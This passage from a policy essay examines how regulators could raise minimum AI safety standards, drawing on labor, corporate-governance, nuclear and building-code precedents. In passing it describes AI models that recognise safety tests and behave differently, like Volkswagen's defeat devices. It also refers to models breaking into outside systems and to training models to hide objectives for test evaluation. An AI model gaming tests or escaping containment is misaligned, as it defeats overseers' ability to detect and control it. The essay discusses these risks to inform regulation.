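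A regulator could start from the best practice SaferAI found on each point across the twelve Frameworks, rather than from the best company overall. Those practices are already in writing, so companies can no longer hide them. Japan's averaging would be a mistake, though, because a developer's three safe models don't make up for a fourth that helps someone build a weapon.

### Ranking companies and letting them explain

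In 2000 Charles Sabel, Dara O'Rourke and Archon Fung proposed a similar scheme for factory working conditions, called "ratcheting labor standards". Companies would open their suppliers' factories to outside monitors, who would publish the results and rank the companies. The best practice among comparable factories would become the provisional minimum for the rest. A central council would check the monitors and pool what they learned. Companies could earn credit for improving as well as for their current level, so one that admitted to poor conditions could still benefit by improving them.

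No government adopted the whole scheme, so the evidence on it is indirect. Richard Locke and colleagues studied Nike's audits of more than 800 supplier factories in 51 countries and concluded in 2007 that monitoring alone had produced only limited results. Nike's audits lacked the public rankings that Sabel and his co-authors considered essential, so the study is better evidence about the limits of audits than about their proposal.

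Their critics objected that some protections, such as a ban on forced labour, shouldn't depend on what comparable factories manage. AI regulation also needs fixed minimums, which rankings can raise standards above but can't replace. For example, a developer shouldn't get extra credit for keeping dangerous tests off the internet because its rivals don't, or be excused for failing to do so because it has improved since last year.

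Since the Cadbury report of 1992, Britain's listed companies have had to follow a code of good governance for their boards or explain why they don't. A company that departs from the code openly has broken no rule, so it has little reason to hide the departure. The EU Code similarly asks a developer to justify testing a model without an independent evaluator.

The British results are mixed. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that a growing number followed the code. Those that didn't often gave investors standard explanations containing very little information. Arcot and Bruno also found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed well, which suggests that forcing every company to comply would have done some harm.

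Comply-or-explain seems best for practices that most companies could adopt but a few have good reasons to avoid. British shareholders can vote against directors whose explanations are poor. Nobody has a similar vote on an AI Framework, so an official has to read the explanations and reply to the empty ones.

### Requiring results or methods

A regulator can require a result, such as "no model reaches an outside system during a test", or a method, such as running the test on machines with no internet connection. Requiring a result discourages candour less, because a company that invents a better way to contain its models can describe it without worrying that officials will make every company, including itself, use it forever.

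But the regulator has to be able to observe the result. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model that recognises a safety test could produce the same false result without anyone at the company intending it.

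Results can also appear too late to stop a poor method from spreading. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that stated how a building should perform. Builders tried new cladding and untreated timber, and officials approved thousands of houses before leaks and rot showed, years later, that the methods didn't work. A 2009 report for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. The new code was only one cause, along with weak inspection and poor workmanship.

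Break-ins by AI models are relatively easy to observe, because the system that the model entered usually has an owner. Regulators can therefore base minimum requirements for containment mostly on results. For a catastrophe that may never happen, or may happen only once, they have to base requirements more on methods. They can still give companies some flexibility by describing one acceptable method and letting a company show that another is at least as good, as the US nuclear regulator does in its regulatory guides.

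### Guidance that expires

An expiry date on guidance lowers the cost k in the model, because a company has less to fear from a bad requirement that will lapse in two years.

American states tested automatic expiry on a large scale in the 1970s. Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, which closed state agencies unless legislators renewed them, and more than thirty states followed within about five years. By 1990 roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of time and ended few agencies, partly because the people who depended on an agency lobbied to keep it. A page of guidance should be easier to review than a whole agency, but the EU's repeated renewals of conditional drug approvals also suggest that officials tend to extend whatever is about to expire.

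Letting guidance expire can be dangerous too. If guidance on containment expired before the regulator had replaced it, developers could argue that nothing specific applied to them. It would be safer to let the approved method expire but keep the underlying duty in force, so that a company without new guidance has to justify its own choice of method.

### Reopening what a regulator has accepted

New guidance usually applies to the next filing, but sometimes a regulator learns that a filing it has already accepted is inadequate and has to decide whether to reopen it. Early mistakes become permanent if reopening is too hard, but if it is too easy, companies can't plan and may regret having been frank.

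Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) backfit rule, staff who want to change the requirements for an approved power plant must normally show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. This applies even if staff have only changed their interpretation of an existing regulation. The NRC can skip the cost test if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, if it is defining what adequate protection requires, or if the plant doesn't comply with existing rules or its own written commitments.

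The compliance exception does not cover every approval that staff later consider wrong. In October 2015 NRC staff told Exelon, a power company, that they had been wrong to accept part of the safety analysis for its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. The dispute was over how certain valves would behave in an accident. Staff treated the matter as non-compliance, so they did not need a cost analysis. Exelon appealed, and in September 2016 the agency's senior manager agreed with the company. The earlier staff had known the relevant facts, so the later staff had changed their judgement rather than corrected an oversight.

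The cost test also works badly for rare disasters. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, NRC staff recommended that some American reactors of a similar design add filters to the vents that release pressure in an emergency. The calculated benefit didn't cover the cost, because the estimated probability of a severe accident was very low, so staff had to rely on broader arguments about several layers of protection. The commissioners didn't order the filters, and in 2015 they ended work on a rule that might have required filters. They may have been right. But the nuclear industry had decades of operating data to base its estimates on, and without comparable data, an AI regulator that had to calculate the benefit of preventing a model's escape could argue about the probability indefinitely.

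British nuclear operators have more responsibility for keeping their plants up to date. About every ten years, they must compare a plant with modern standards and make any reasonably practicable improvements. This approach suits AI better, and the EU Code's regular updates already resemble it. There is also less reason to protect old approvals for AI, because developers often replace a model within a year, whereas a reactor may run for 60 years and cost billions to alter.

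An AI regulator could still give written reasons, as the NRC does. It could reopen an accepted filing at once if the company had left out important facts, or if new evidence pointed to a severe risk. Any other improvement would wait for the next scheduled filing. If the new evidence came from the company, the regulator should require a fix but not fine the company for the weakness it reported. Without that protection, the most honest companies would have their filings reopened most often.

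### Who would set the floors for AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complained in November 2025 that SB 53 requires no "level of sufficiency" in companies' commitments and lets a company drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

Under the November 2026 recommendations to Governor Newsom, the state would instead set the baseline for all AI companies. Companies would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California. The state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

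Legislators would still have to decide how detailed the standards will be. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations, has argued in earlier work that governments should set the outcomes and let licensed private regulators choose the methods. The plan to cover all AI companies could also lower the baseline. SB 53 puts most of its duties on a few large developers, and a standard that a small start-up can meet may require very little of OpenAI. A separate, higher minimum standard for the most capable models would avoid this.

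In Washington, companies are setting their own standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported at the end of September that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the White House announced the accord's first deadlines, under which each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

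According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies must have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This describes a result, and a sensible one after the summer's break-ins. But "internal" suggests that each of the six companies will write its own standard, so the minimums may differ.

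Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also promised to announce a roadmap for their technical controls, but their commitments with deadlines don't include publishing the standards themselves. If the standards stay private, no company's good ideas will become a rule for everyone, and neither California nor the AI Office will learn from them.

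Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's approach or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). This matters for raising requirements over time because a federal law that overrode state laws would prevent states from trying higher minimum requirements first.

### The risk of freezing immature methods

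Companies object that it is too early for any fixed minimum standard. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure many of the risks, and a method that looks good in 2027 may be useless by 2028. The law would still require developers to spend money on it. The objection has some support, since METR's example of a cyberattack tier fell behind the best models in thirteen months.

But leaving everything to the companies also locks in current practice, because common habits become the standard by default. A company can keep its cybersecurity tests off the internet, protect its model weights and let an independent person check its work. These precautions don't depend on new science, so regulators could set firm minimum requirements for them now.

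ARI proposes letting federal agencies set standards that draw on the best practices in companies' commitments. It also wants agencies to be able to update what a Framework must cover, because Congress may take years to amend a law and could "lock in a standard that cannot keep up". But basing standards on companies' commitments brings back the ratchet effect, because a company that expected its promises to become law would promise less. The agency could reduce this effect by drawing on many companies and on outside research, and by announcing in advance how it would choose practices.

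Letting companies use an equally good alternative to the method a regulator has named is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Even if the engineers prefer another method, a cautious lawyer will usually recommend the named one because nobody has to defend it. In the least mature areas, a regulator would do better not to name a method.

A regulator could ask for evidence of how well a company's tests work. Researchers can deliberately train a model to hide an objective, then measure how often a test catches it. The regulator could require every developer to report that figure, including the failures, and to explain how the trained models differ from real ones. It could raise the minimum as the tests improve, basing the new level on outside evaluators' results so that a company wouldn't raise its own minimum by reporting a good score.
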